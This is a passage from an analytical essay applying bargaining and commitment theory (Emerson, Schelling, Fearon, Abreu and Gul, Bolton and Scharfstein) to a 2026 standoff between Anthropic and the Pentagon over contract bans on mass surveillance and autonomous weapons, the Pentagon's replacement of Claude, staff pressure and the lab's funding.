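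### Power as the other side's dependence

The sociologist Richard Emerson put the idea more generally in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962): A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. B depends on A more when B wants what A can provide more, and less when B can get it elsewhere more easily. Emerson criticized researchers who ranked people from more to less powerful, because a person can dominate one acquaintance and give way to another. A lab can likewise be strong against a customer that relies on its model and weak against the company that rents it computers.

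Two sides can also depend heavily on each other. Emerson argued that their power doesn't cancel out in that case, since each can still do the other a lot of harm. The Pentagon and Anthropic were in roughly this position in February, when the Pentagon relied on Claude for classified work and Anthropic relied on sales to companies that the Pentagon could influence.

Emerson listed four ways for the weaker side to strengthen its position. It can care less about what the stronger side provides, find other sources, give the stronger side more reason to value the relationship, or join with others so that the stronger side has no alternative. A government that depends on one lab can usually find other sources. A lab that depends on a government has fewer choices, and joining with others requires its competitors to refuse too.

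The weaker side can also change its values until giving in hurts less. Emerson thought this was common but pointed out that it doesn't change the balance of power, so the stronger side can soon make another demand. A lab that persuaded itself that domestic surveillance was acceptable would end that dispute but remain just as vulnerable to the next demand.

### When the disputed term is yes or no

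The formula assumes that the sides can split the gain however they like. They usually can when they bargain over a price, but a contract either forbids the use of a model in fully autonomous weapons or it doesn't. A customer could normally pay a lab to drop a ban, but not if the ban is a red line.

Suppose there are only two possible contracts. With the ban, the lab gets 65 and the government 35. Without it, the government gets 85 and the lab 15, because its leaders would hate what they had signed. Each side accepts a contract only if it is better than staying in dispute.

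| Lab earns in the dispute | Government earns in the dispute | Split between lab and government if the term is divisible | Result if the term is yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 65–35 | The ban stays |
| 40 | 40 | 50–50 | No deal |
| 10 | 10 | 50–50 | Either side may win |
| 10 | 40 | 35–65 | The ban goes |

When the lab would earn 40 without a deal and the government 10, the lab turns down the contract worth 15 to it, and the government settles for the one worth 35 to it. A good substitute for the lab raises what the government can get without it to 40. If the term were divisible, that would leave the lab 15 points worse off. Because the term is not divisible, the government rejects the contract worth 35 and the relationship ends.

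If both sides earn only 10, each prefers either contract to the dispute. Whoever holds out longer wins, so this case is the war of attrition again. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein found a similar problem in dividing a dollar. If the sides can split it only into whole cents and both are very patient, any division can be an equilibrium. A choice between two contracts is much coarser than a choice among whole-cent splits.

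A lab that earns 40 during the dispute keeps its red line in both of its rows, whether or not the government needs the lab. The government's need determines only whether the lab also keeps the customer. That need matters more for a lab that earns 10 and can't afford a long dispute. Such a lab has a chance of keeping the line if the government has no substitute, but gives in if the government has a good one.

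Negotiators can sometimes make a yes-or-no term divisible by leaving its wording vague. A ban on "mass" surveillance leaves open how many people must be watched before it applies, and lawyers could argue for years about when a weapon is "fully" autonomous. Both sides can sign and tell their supporters they won, in effect dividing the unclear cases between them. In March, people on both sides of the dispute told Axios that compromise language was one possible way out, though they doubted that the wording OpenAI had accepted would be enough for Anthropic.

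Vague wording suits some disputes, but it would have suited this one poorly because Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude. The Pentagon would have decided most unclear cases by itself, and Anthropic might never have heard about them. The two sides were also arguing over who gets to decide, and vague wording would have given the Pentagon that authority without saying so.

Another method is to add other issues to the deal. Axios suggested that Anthropic could donate to Trump Accounts, a program that gives newborns $1,000 to invest, or support policies that both sides favored. The government would then get something in return for leaving the bans in place. But a source familiar with Hegseth's thinking told Axios that there was nothing to discuss unless Anthropic accepted all lawful uses, which again left the company with a yes-or-no choice.

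### How hard Claude was to replace

Claude had a long head start at the Pentagon. In late 2024, Anthropic became the first AI company to get a model approved for classified networks, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. Anthropic worked there through a partnership with Amazon and the defense software company Palantir. Understanding AI wrote during the week of the ultimatum that Claude had until recently been the only large language model authorized for classified projects. The Pentagon had authorized Grok, made by Elon Musk's xAI, only a few days earlier.

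The Pentagon used Claude mostly to make sense of large amounts of information. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, told Scientific American that Claude worked more like a chatbot on top of existing software than an independent agent, and that it had no connection to weapons. That made the model itself fairly easy to replace. A source close to Palantir said installing a new one was simple.

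Replacing everything around the model was slower. Any new model needed security approvals, and Kahn said even installing Microsoft Office takes months at the Pentagon. The staff who had used Claude most would also have to learn a new model's weaknesses. Kahn worried that they would keep checking for Claude's typical mistakes and miss the new model's.

This was harder because the US military was using Claude in its war with Iran. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in mid-March that it would take more than a month even to start moving off Anthropic's products. Axios reported that some federal leaders privately wanted to keep Anthropic for both warfare and cyber defense. They thought the company was a big reason the United States was probably six to twelve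 months ahead of China in using AI for defense.

The Pentagon nonetheless finished the job in about seven months:

- **March:** The 180-day removal order gave the department until about the start of September.
- **June:** The Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). A week later it announced that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*.
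- **August:** ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, according to Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*.
- **September:** Michael put the classified work already moved at about 90%, in Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). He said that Palantir's Maven Smart System, which the military uses to sort and analyze intelligence, had switched months before.
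- **October:** The BBC learned that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, in a report carried by Prensa Libre as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026).

The June and September figures measure different things, so a reliable pace can't be calculated from them. The Pentagon also missed its original end-of-August target because Claude was built into several systems, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean summary of the BBC's reporting.

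It is less clear how well the replacements work. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said in October that the change had had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Michael claimed that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. Both men have reasons to say the switch went well, since Michael led the failed talks and Palantir sells the ability to switch models.

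An unnamed US official gave a less positive account in September. The official pays for Claude at home and said it does in 20 minutes what takes four hours on government systems. But the official mostly blamed GenAI.mil, which didn't let users build AI agents or connect a model to their email, so Claude might have been just as slow there.

The Pentagon depended heavily on Claude in February and hardly at all by October. Yet it blacklisted Anthropic at the start of the Iran war, when it would have been most willing to compromise if need alone decided the outcome.

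One explanation is that officials were looking further ahead. Suppose the government in the example cares about the next four years, and gets 10 until its substitute is ready and 40 afterward. If the substitute takes six months, the government averages about 36, slightly more than the 35 it would get by accepting the ban. If the substitute takes a year, it averages 32.5 and should accept. A lab's bargaining power depends on how long it would take to replace, and a few months may be too short to make the government accept, even if those months are very unpleasant.

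The phase-out made those months much easier for the Pentagon, which kept using Claude while it prepared to do without it. Anthropic could hardly have prevented this, since it couldn't switch off models it had already delivered. Withdrawing support during a war would also have seemed to confirm the Pentagon's argument that Anthropic was an untrustworthy supplier.

The Pentagon may also have cared more about the precedent for other suppliers than about Claude. If so, the contract with the bans was worth far less to the Pentagon than its need for Claude suggested.

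### Government demand for Mythos

A new model can make a customer dependent again. In March Anthropic was privately warning officials that its next models would be far more capable at cyberattack and cyber defense. Axios expected the government's cyber specialists to push to keep access to Anthropic's models if the company stayed ahead.

Some evidence suggests that they did. In April, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was starting to deploy Mythos. One part of the Pentagon was therefore adopting a new Anthropic model while the Pentagon as a whole was removing the old ones. In September, Curi described the Trump administration as not entirely aligned on Anthropic.

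This demand did not get Anthropic off the blacklist. Hegseth wrote in June that the Pentagon had thrown the company out "forever". Two days earlier, Anthropic had taken Mythos 5 and another new model, Fable 5, offline because the Commerce Department had barred foreign nationals from using them, Roytburg reported. A government that thinks a model is very powerful may want to buy it, which gives the lab bargaining power, but it may also want to restrict who else can buy it, and such restrictions take away some of the lab's other customers.

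### Whether a lab can use its leverage twice

Critics of this view argue that a lab can use its leverage only once, because a customer that has been refused has good reason to make sure it can't happen again. Emerson, who anticipated this problem, considered unequal relationships unstable because the stronger side tends to use its power, which pushes the weaker side to look for alternatives.

Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, turn this into advice for militaries. They use "withdrawal leverage" to mean the bargaining power a supplier gains because it could suspend or narrow access to its model. They recommend that militaries treat models as replaceable parts and keep the rules, the records and the final approval of actions in systems they own. They also recommend checking, before buying, whether a mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy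 or withdrew. They argue for this design but don't test it. The Pentagon moved in the same direction in June, when it announced that it would "no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider".

If a lab wins because its customer needs it, the win may last only until the customer has a substitute. A government could plan for this from the start. It could accept a lab's ban while it has no substitute, spend a year preparing one, and then demand that the lab drop the ban.

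However, a lab may lose this kind of leverage even if it saves it for a more important occasion. The Pentagon had authorized Grok for classified systems before Anthropic refused the ultimatum. Michael said that relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because the best model changes monthly or even weekly. If he is right, the Pentagon would have added other suppliers anyway, and the refusal only made it do so sooner.

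Easy switching could also help Anthropic. Sankar said that Pentagon users who build AI applications now pick their own models. If the Pentagon ever lifts the ban on Anthropic, a clearly better Claude could win those users back without a long migration. They could leave again just as easily, so Anthropic would have to stay well ahead of its competitors to have any influence over the terms.

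## The view that a refusal is believed when giving in would cost more

A lab can protect a red line by making sure that abandoning it would seriously harm the lab. Suppose half of a lab's researchers would resign if it let the government use its models for mass surveillance. The government could threaten to cancel a large contract and still expect a refusal, because the lab would lose more by agreeing.

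A lab does better to refuse if *D* is less than *V* + *K*, where *D* is what the dispute will cost it, *V* is what its leaders would pay to keep the line for its own sake, and *K* is what conceding would cost in lost staff, customers and trust. The profitable lab in the earlier example faced a dispute costing $5 billion a year for 34.5 months, or about $14.4 billion, so it had to value its red line at more than that to justify refusing. But if dropping the line would drive away customers worth $3 billion a year for five years, *K* is $15 billion, and the lab should refuse even if its leaders don't care about the line itself.

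Outsiders can estimate *K* more easily than *V*. A government can't know what a lab's leaders are thinking, but it can find out who works at the lab, who buys from it and what the lab has promised its employees and customers.

### How a bargainer ties its own hands

Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), later a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), explained why a bargainer might deliberately raise its own *K*. In his example, a buyer wants to pay $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. The seller knows this and ignores the buyer's claim that $16,000 is his limit. The buyer then makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third party that he won't pay more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in all, so the seller has to take $16,000 or lose the sale.

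The seller can pay the third party a small sum to cancel the bet. Schelling noted that bets with many people would be harder to undo. A lab's promise to one large investor to keep a red line has a similar weakness to a bet with one person, since a government can pressure the investor to release the lab. If the lab makes the promise to thousands of employees and customers, nobody can negotiate a release with all of them.

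Schelling also listed financial resources and the ability to withstand losses among the qualities that can be a handicap in bargaining. A rich lab might survive the mass resignation that giving in would cause, so a government can hope that it will give in. A lab that would collapse without its researchers can't give in, and a government that understands this has less reason to press it. This is nearly the opposite of the view that the side with larger reserves wins.

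One of his examples resembles the situation of a lab with idealistic staff. Before wage talks, union leaders often persuaded their members that the employer could afford $2 an hour and that only incompetent negotiators would return with less. The leaders then couldn't accept an offer of $1.60 even if they wanted to, because the members would strike or replace them. A lab's leaders do something similar when they tell every recruit that the company will never build certain things.

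The tactic works only if people can see both the promise and the outcome, which is a serious problem for red lines in military work. Employees can't punish a concession they never hear about, and very few of them may see a contract for classified systems. A lab's published ban may therefore be quite believable even if its promise to interpret the ban strictly is not.

Schelling thought principles made better commitments than numbers, since a bargainer who insists on $2.07 has no obvious reason to refuse $2.02. By this reasoning, a ban on fully autonomous weapons is a better commitment than a limit on how many targets a model may select per day.

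People can break most promises if they accept a penalty, and later economists studied how the penalty affects bargaining. In *A bargaining model based on the commitment tactic* (Muthoo, 1996), each side announces the share it wants and incurs a penalty if it accepts less. The side whose penalty rises faster as it concedes more gets the larger share. If the lab loses an extra *k* points for each point it concedes and the government loses nothing extra, the lab's share is (1 + *k*)/(2 + *k*), which is half when *k* is zero and two-thirds when *k* is one. Neither side incurs a penalty in the end, because both foresee the result and announce compatible shares.

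Vincent Crawford found in 1982 that bargaining can fail completely if neither side knows how hard the other will find it to back down. According to Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, Crawford also showed that some risk of failure is unavoidable when backing down is unlikely to be very hard. Each side is then tempted to make a bold demand because the other will probably be able to retreat, but occasionally neither can.

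### Tied hands and sunk costs

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways for a country's leader to show resolve. The first is tying hands, which means doing something that will hurt the leader only if they later back down, such as making a vow that voters will remember. The second is sinking costs, which means paying up front for something, such as mobilizing troops, whatever happens next.

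Tied hands change what the leader will want to do later. Purely sunk costs don't, because the money is gone either way, but they are still evidence that the leader cares about the issue, since a leader who cared little would not have spent so much on it.

In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, even though this makes war more likely. A vow can win a crisis outright, but it leaves a leader with no good way out if the other side doesn't yield.

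CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, applied these ideas to AI in 2023. It classed public promises to test models as tied hands and spending on test facilities as sunk costs. Labs often use a mixture of methods to defend a red line.

| Step by the lab | Cost the lab pays either way | Extra cost if the lab concedes |
|---|---|---|
| Public statement | Very little, unless it provokes retaliation | Staff, customers and journalists can hold it against the lab |
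| Charter | Legal work and less freedom for managers | Managers need the consent of whoever can amend it |
| Term in the disputed contract | A lower price or a lost sale | Little, because the lab can drop its own term |
| The same promise to other customers | Perhaps some lost sales | Those customers may leave or sue |
| Lawsuit against the government | Legal fees and managers' time | Some embarrassment if the lab drops the case |

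A charter constrains a lab only if the people who can amend it would resist changing it. If the chief executive controls the board and the board can quickly rewrite the charter, the charter is little more credible than a public statement.

The contract term itself did surprisingly little to bind Anthropic. Its two bans restricted the Pentagon, and Anthropic could have removed them with a signature. Removing them would have hurt the company mostly because of what it had said elsewhere, above all Amodei's public refusal the day before the deadline.

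That kind of publicity may also have cost Anthropic money from the start. In August, Judge Lin found that the administration had retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticizing its negotiating position, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*. If she was right, speaking out both made it harder for Anthropic to back down and lost it money, which would make it a stronger signal than an ordinary press release.

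Anthropic's lawsuit is weaker evidence of resolve than its cost suggests, because the company could hope to recover far more revenue by winning than it spent on lawyers. Suing therefore made sense even for a company ready to compromise.

The Pentagon had also made it harder for itself to back down. An exception for Anthropic would have broken with Hegseth's January memorandum, and it would have embarrassed him because his deadline had become public before it expired.

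### The chance that the other side will never concede

A government often can't tell whether a lab is really unable to give in. Abreu and Gul's *Bargaining and Reputation* (2000) models bargaining in which each side thinks the other might be an inflexible type that will never concede. A flexible side can then gain by pretending to be inflexible.

Two sides divide something worth 1. Side *i* demands a share *a_i*, and the two demands add up to more than 1. If side *j* concedes, side *i* gets *a_i* and side *j* gets the remaining 1 − *a_i*. Neither side gets anything until one concedes. Side *i* is inflexible with probability *z_i*, and only side *i* knows whether it is. Its discount rate is *r_i*, so a short delay *dt* reduces the value of whatever it is waiting for by a fraction *r_i·dt*.

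Consider a flexible lab, L, facing a government, G. If the lab concedes now, it gets 1 − *a_G*.

- Waiting for a short time *dt* delays that payment and costs the lab *r_L*(1 − *a_G*)*dt*.
- If the government concedes at rate *λ_G*, it does so in that time with probability *λ_G·dt*. The lab then gets *a_L* instead of 1 − *a_G*, an improvement of *a_L* + *a_G* − 1.
- The lab will leave its timing to chance only if the cost and the expected gain are equal, so *λ_G* = *r_L*(1 − *a_G*)/(*a_L* + *a_G* − 1).

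The same reasoning from the government's position gives the lab's rate. In general, side *i* concedes at the rate

*λ_i* = *r_j*(1 − *a_i*)/(*a_i* + *a_j* − 1)

So far this is the basic war of attrition, in which each side's quitting rate depends on the other side's costs. Once inflexible types are added, only a flexible side ever concedes, so each day that a side refuses makes it more likely that the side is inflexible. That probability is the side's reputation, and it grows at the rate *λ_i* until it reaches 1.

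Both reputations have to reach certainty at the same moment. If the lab's reputation reached certainty first, a flexible government would know that the lab would never concede, so it would concede at once. But a flexible lab would expect this and stop conceding shortly before, and then its reputation couldn't have kept growing at the required rate.

If neither side conceded at the start, side *i* would need a time *T_i* = −ln(*z_i*)/*λ_i* to reach certainty. These times usually differ, so the slower side has to catch up. It does this by conceding immediately with some probability. If it hasn't conceded after that first moment, its reputation jumps to the level it needs. Levin (2006), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, a set of notes on the model, gives the slower side's chance of conceding at once as

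1 − *z_i* · *z_j*^(−*λ_i*/*λ_j*)

This is the only equilibrium, whereas the basic war of attrition has many. Abreu and Gul also proved that, once both sides have made their demands, the outcome doesn't depend on who makes offers or when, as long as both can make them often.

### How runway matters when principle is at stake

Suppose the lab and the government each demand 0.8. Their demands exceed what is available by 0.6, and whoever concedes gets 0.2. The government thinks there is a 30% chance that the lab is inflexible, and the lab thinks there is a 10% chance that the government is. The lab discounts the future at 0.3 a year, so a dollar a year from now is worth 74 cents to it. The government discounts at 0.15, so the same dollar is worth 86 cents to it.

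The lab then concedes at a rate of 0.15 × 0.2/0.6 = 0.05 a year, and the government at 0.3 × 0.2/0.6 = 0.1 a year. The lab would need 24.1 years to build a reputation of 100% and the government 23.0 years. The lab is slightly slower, so it concedes at once with probability 1 − 0.3 × 0.1^(−0.5), or about 5%.

If a short runway doubles the lab's discount rate to 0.6, the lab's rate of conceding stays at 0.05, but the government's doubles to 0.2, and the government needs only 11.5 years to reach certainty. The lab is now much further behind the government in reaching certainty, and its chance of conceding at once rises to about 47%. That figure includes the possibility that the lab is inflexible and never concedes. For a flexible lab, the chance rises from about 7% to 67%.

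The government puts the chance that the lab is principled at 30% whether its runway is long or short. Money matters because the government can't tell whether the lab would go bankrupt for its red line or is waiting to see if the government backs down. A short runway makes waiting more expensive for the second kind of lab. The government knows this, so its expected share rises from 0.23 to 0.48.

A stronger reputation can make up for a shorter runway, at least up to a point. The table shows which side may concede immediately and how likely it is to do so.

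| Chance that the lab is inflexible | Lab's discount rate is 0.3 | Lab's discount rate is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Lab, 68% | Lab, 82% |
| 30% | Lab, 5% | Lab, 47% |
| 40% | Government, 38% | Lab, 29% |
| 60% | Government, 72% | Government, 23% |

With the longer runway, the lab becomes the stronger side once its reputation passes 32%, compared with 56% with the shorter one. A lab that expects to be short of money therefore has more reason to make binding commitments in advance.

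A smaller demand also helps the lab. If the patient lab with a 30% reputation asks for 0.7 instead of 0.8, the government becomes the weaker side and concedes immediately half the time. The government now gets 0.3 by conceding, so it loses more by waiting. Anthropic had given up most of its restrictions before the ultimatum and kept only two. In this model, having fewer restrictions to defend made its refusal more believable, provided the Pentagon didn't take the earlier concessions as a sign that more would follow.

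Disputes in the model unfold too slowly to be realistic. Half of the disputes in the first example would last more than four years, and nine months of refusing would raise the lab's reputation only from 32% to 33%. A court would normally rule long before either side had proved anything by waiting. The model also assumes that neither side gains anything during the dispute, so the shares must represent what each would gain beyond what it gets from other customers or suppliers.

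It does predict that a refusal is stronger evidence of a lab's principles when the lab can barely afford it. If the lab with the short runway is still refusing after the first day, its reputation rises from 30% to 56%, because a flexible lab in its position would probably have given in. The patient lab's reputation rises only to 32%.

Abreu and Gul found that if inflexible types are very rare but could insist on many different shares, delay disappears and the two sides divide the gain according to their patience. The patient lab would get a third of the gain and the impatient one a fifth. Levin points out that Nash's bargaining solution gives the same split, so the reputation model is close to the view that bargaining power decides the outcome.

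*Reputational Spillovers* (Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser, 2026) describes an experiment by Embrey and colleagues (2015) based on Abreu and Gul's model. Participants responded to the chance that an opponent was obstinate, but they made more aggressive demands and held out longer than the model predicts.

### The Pentagon's reputation with other labs

The Pentagon was also negotiating with OpenAI, Google and xAI in February. Someone involved admitted that the dispute also served to show those three labs how the Pentagon meant to negotiate, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma*. This tactic fits Schelling's view that a union dealing with many employers could stake its reputation on each negotiation, while an employer dealing with only one union could not.

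Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser found that having more to lose by giving in can leave a player worse off. In their model, one central player bargains with two opponents at the same time. Everyone sees every concession, so if the central player gives in to one opponent, the other learns that it is flexible. This link between the disputes makes no difference when the central player is at least as reputable as both opponents. If one opponent has the strongest reputation of the three, the link never helps the central player and can hurt it.

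The most reputable opponent doesn't benefit from the link either. It can lose, while the least reputable opponent can gain, especially if the central player has more at stake in the other dispute. Under the model, if the Pentagon thought Anthropic was the most likely of all to hold out, a less stubborn lab might have got better terms because of Anthropic's fight. But if the Pentagon looked at least as inflexible as Anthropic, the fight wouldn't have changed anyone's terms.

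### What staff can do to a lab that gives in

The best-known case of staff making a military contract hard for a company to keep is Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. Google's work on it set off a damaging internal fight in 2018. Nolan (2026) writes in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* that employees' objections contributed to Google's decision not to renew the contract. Amazon and Microsoft took over the work.

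Maven shows that employees can change a large company's decision, but it is only a loose test of a red line. Google had made no public promise, so its employees forced it to adopt a position rather than keep one. The government also wasn't threatening to ruin the company. Google could give up one contract and keep the rest of its business, so *D* was small and the harm from even moderate unrest could exceed it.

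Axios reported in February 2026 that companies negotiating with the Pentagon might fear similar revolts among their engineers. By the evening of 26 February, more than 160 people at Google and more than 40 at OpenAI had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's two limits, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines* reported that more than 100 Google AI employees also asked Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, for the same red lines.

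The open letter had nearly 900 signatures by 10 March. That was less than half a percent of the two companies' combined workforce, since Google's parent company alone employed nearly 200,000 people. But the percentage probably understates the pressure, because most employees don't build AI models, and a few hundred who do would be very hard to replace. Dean joined more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind in a court brief supporting Anthropic.

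OpenAI signed its deal with the Pentagon anyway. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led its hardware and robotics work, resigned over the deal, saying the limits on surveillance and lethal autonomy had deserved more deliberation. A few days after the signing, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that they might approve of one military operation and disapprove of another, but "You don't get to weigh in on that." Techdirt quoted the remark from a partial transcript that CNBC had reviewed.

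Staff pressure at OpenAI was therefore real but too weak to stop the deal. Signing a letter is a much smaller sacrifice for an employee than resigning, and one prominent resignation is far from a mass departure. A government that looked only at the number of signatures would have overestimated how much accepting its terms would hurt the company.

Giving in might have hurt Anthropic more, because it had publicly refused and it recruits and sells partly on its reputation for safety. Researchers who joined because of that reputation could easily find work elsewhere, and potential recruits would have one less reason to choose Anthropic over a competitor. Nobody has measured how many would have left or stayed away, so this part of *K* is a guess.

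Some arithmetic shows how large *K* would have to be. If only the contract had been at stake, conceding would have been a bad trade as soon as it drove away a little more than half a percent of Anthropic's revenue. That is quite plausible for a company whose brand rests on safety. (Anthropic gained customers after it refused, which suggests that some buyers did care.)

The designation made refusing much harder to justify on commercial grounds. If it had cost Anthropic $3 billion a year, conceding would have been as expensive only if it drove away about a sixth of the company's projected $18 billion in revenue. That is possible, but many business customers would have had to leave over a clause in a military contract. The commercial cost of conceding can better explain why Anthropic gave up the contract than why it kept refusing after Hegseth's threat. The company's leaders probably also cared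 about the red lines themselves, or expected the courts to reduce the cost of refusing.

### When a promise blocks a deal both sides want

Public promises can leave two sides stuck in a dispute that both would like to end. Schelling warned of this, and it is why tied hands raise the risk of war in Fearon's model.

The talks in March may be an example. Michael told Amodei in an email on 4 March that the two sides were very close. Axios reported that many people at Anthropic or advising Amodei believed they had been "within inches" of a deal that should have satisfied both sides, and wanted Amodei and the Pentagon to revive the talks quietly. But the day after his email, Michael announced that there was no active negotiation.

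By then it had become difficult for either side to move. Hegseth had publicly insisted on all lawful uses, and Amodei had said publicly that he couldn't accept that. The obvious compromise was wording similar to OpenAI's, but Amodei had called OpenAI's approach "safety theater," and his own employees could have quoted that against him if he had signed something similar.

Schelling's remedy was for a negotiator who wants a concession to give the opponent an excuse, by helping them argue that it is consistent with everything they said before. Hegseth could have accepted a clause that described existing limits on surveillance, and Amodei could have presented the same clause as a ban. This is easier to arrange in private, which may be why Amodei's advisers wanted quiet talks. But such an excuse also makes the original promise less believable next time.

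The reports don't prove that the promises caused the failure. Michael may have exaggerated how close the two sides were to a deal so that Anthropic would keep talking. The little that remained unsettled could also have been the whole disagreement, since two sides can agree on all of a contract except one sentence. Personal hostility also played a part. Michael had called Amodei a liar with a "God-complex," and almost everyone else involved told Axios that there would have been a deal if not for Hegseth and Amodei.

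The advisers' wish for a deal also casts some doubt on the idea that Anthropic's staff would have punished any compromise. Some of the people closest to the company thought it could sign the right wording without abandoning its principles. Anthropic may have been unable to accept "all lawful uses" but fairly free to agree to anything short of it.

### Whether the lab is posturing

A lab could also announce red lines to attract staff and customers while planning to drop them under serious pressure. This is normal behavior in Abreu and Gul's model. The patient lab in the example still has a 68% chance of being flexible after the first day, and a flexible lab keeps refusing in the hope that the government will give in first. Anthropic's refusal is as consistent with this behavior as with sincere conviction, and its reported offer to consider exceptions by telephone is some evidence for the skeptical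 reading.

The usual answer is that a lab's motives matter less once it has made enough promises. Schelling's buyer was willing to pay $17,000 until he made the bet, after which he couldn't afford to. If a lab adopts a red line purely for marketing and then builds its workforce and brand around it, dropping the line will hurt the lab just as much as if the founders had meant it. For a similar reason, the leaders in Fearon's model never bluff, though he admitted that real leaders sometimes seem to and that his model doesn't explain why.

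This answer works only while giving in would still cost the lab more than refusing. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses how the United States could promise not to use very powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival, and identifies two difficulties that also apply to labs. The people who made a promise may leave or change their minds, and the gains from breaking it may grow until the original penalty is trivial by comparison. Losing $1 billion in sales would deter a lab that sells $5 billion a year much more than one that sells $100 billion.

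Employees' influence can fade in the same way. Google gave up its Maven work in 2018 after its staff objected, but in February 2025 it lifted its ban on using AI for weapons and surveillance. A government would have been right to believe Google's refusal in 2018, but that belief would have been wrong by 2025.

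## The view that raising more money makes a lab easier to press

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculated from the company's stock market listing documents that by October 2026 Anthropic had raised about $141 billion and still had about $131 billion of it. If the outcome of a standoff depends on reserves, few companies are better placed to refuse demands. But investors gave Anthropic that money to grow, and it has since promised to spend several times as much on computing.

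On this view, a government that wants to know whether a lab will keep a red line should look at what the lab promised in order to raise money. A small lab with no investors can lose a third of its customers and keep operating at a smaller size. A lab that has leased data centers for years ahead needs more customers every year, so a government can hurt it just by slowing its growth. The lab's investors and lenders may also want the dispute settled, especially if they do business with the same government.

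The reserves view is mostly right that money protects a lab once the lab has it, since shareholders can't ask for their money back. But Axios reasonably counted Anthropic's funding among the things at risk, because a dispute endangers the value of those shares and the lab's chances of raising more money. How much that matters depends on whether the lab needs to raise more.

### Funding that depends on results

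Telser thought a small firm could prepare for a price war by arranging enough funding to survive it. Bolton and Scharfstein (1990), in *A Theory of Predation Based on Agency Problems in Financial Contracting*, explained why investors might not agree to provide that funding.

In their model, an investor pays for a firm's first year but can't observe its profit, so the firm could claim a bad year and keep the difference. To prevent this, the investor threatens to withhold the second year's money unless the firm hands over an amount it could afford only after a good year. The threat discourages the firm from lying, but it also gives a richer rival a reason to drive down the firm's profit.

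Suppose the investor renews the funding with probability *β_H* after a good year and *β_L* after a bad one. The rival can spend *c* to raise the chance of a bad year from *θ* to *μ*, and it gains *M* if the firm loses its funding. The attack makes that more likely by (*β_H* − *β_L*)(*μ* − *θ*), so it pays if

(*β_H* − *β_L*)(*μ* − *θ*)*M* > *c*

Now suppose the attacker is a government instead of a rival, and let *M* be what it gains if the lab has to concede to keep its funding. Suppose *M* is $2 billion and pressure on customers would raise the chance of a bad year from 20% to 50%. If investors renew 95% of the time after a good year and 25% of the time after a bad one, the government should be willing to spend up to $420 million on this pressure. If they renew 75% of the time after a bad year, it should spend at most $120 million.

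A lab can therefore discourage an attack by finding investors who will stay through a bad year. Bolton and Scharfstein showed that patient investors have less power to discipline a firm that hides its profits or wastes their money. In their model, the investor can't tell why a year went badly, but Anthropic's investors could read about the Pentagon's designation in the newspapers and had no reason to mistake it for bad management.

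Investors kept funding Anthropic after Hegseth announced the designation. Three months later, in May, the company raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, up from $380 billion in February, according to SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure*. Its revenue was growing very fast at the time, so the round doesn't show what investors would have done in a bad year.

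Some of Anthropic's funding does resemble the contract in the model. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reviewed the agreements Anthropic had to publish and found that Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets. If a government drove away enough customers for Anthropic to miss a target, the company could lose funding from Google as well as the sales. Anthropic redacted the targets, so outsiders can't tell how close it is to missing one.

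The other agreements are less vulnerable to this kind of attack. Amazon's money depends on how much computing capacity arrives, which has little to do with Anthropic's customers. The chipmaker Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes in place of cash rent for its chips. The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the agreement calls a "Breach Period". Anthropic adds the interest to the debt instead of paying it in cash, so in a dispute the notes would work rather like expensive extra reserves.

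### Investment that a lab can't take back

Vernon's *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971) described how mining and oil companies lost bargaining power to the countries they invested in, a pattern economists call the obsolescing bargain. A country that wants a mine needs foreign money and expertise, so it offers generous terms. Once the company has built a mine it can't move, the government can ask for more.

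Suppose a mine costs $1 billion to build and then earns $150 million a year after running costs. A company that needs a 10% return will build it only if taxes take no more than $50 million a year. After the mine opens, the company would rather keep $1 million a year than abandon it, so the government can take up to $149 million.

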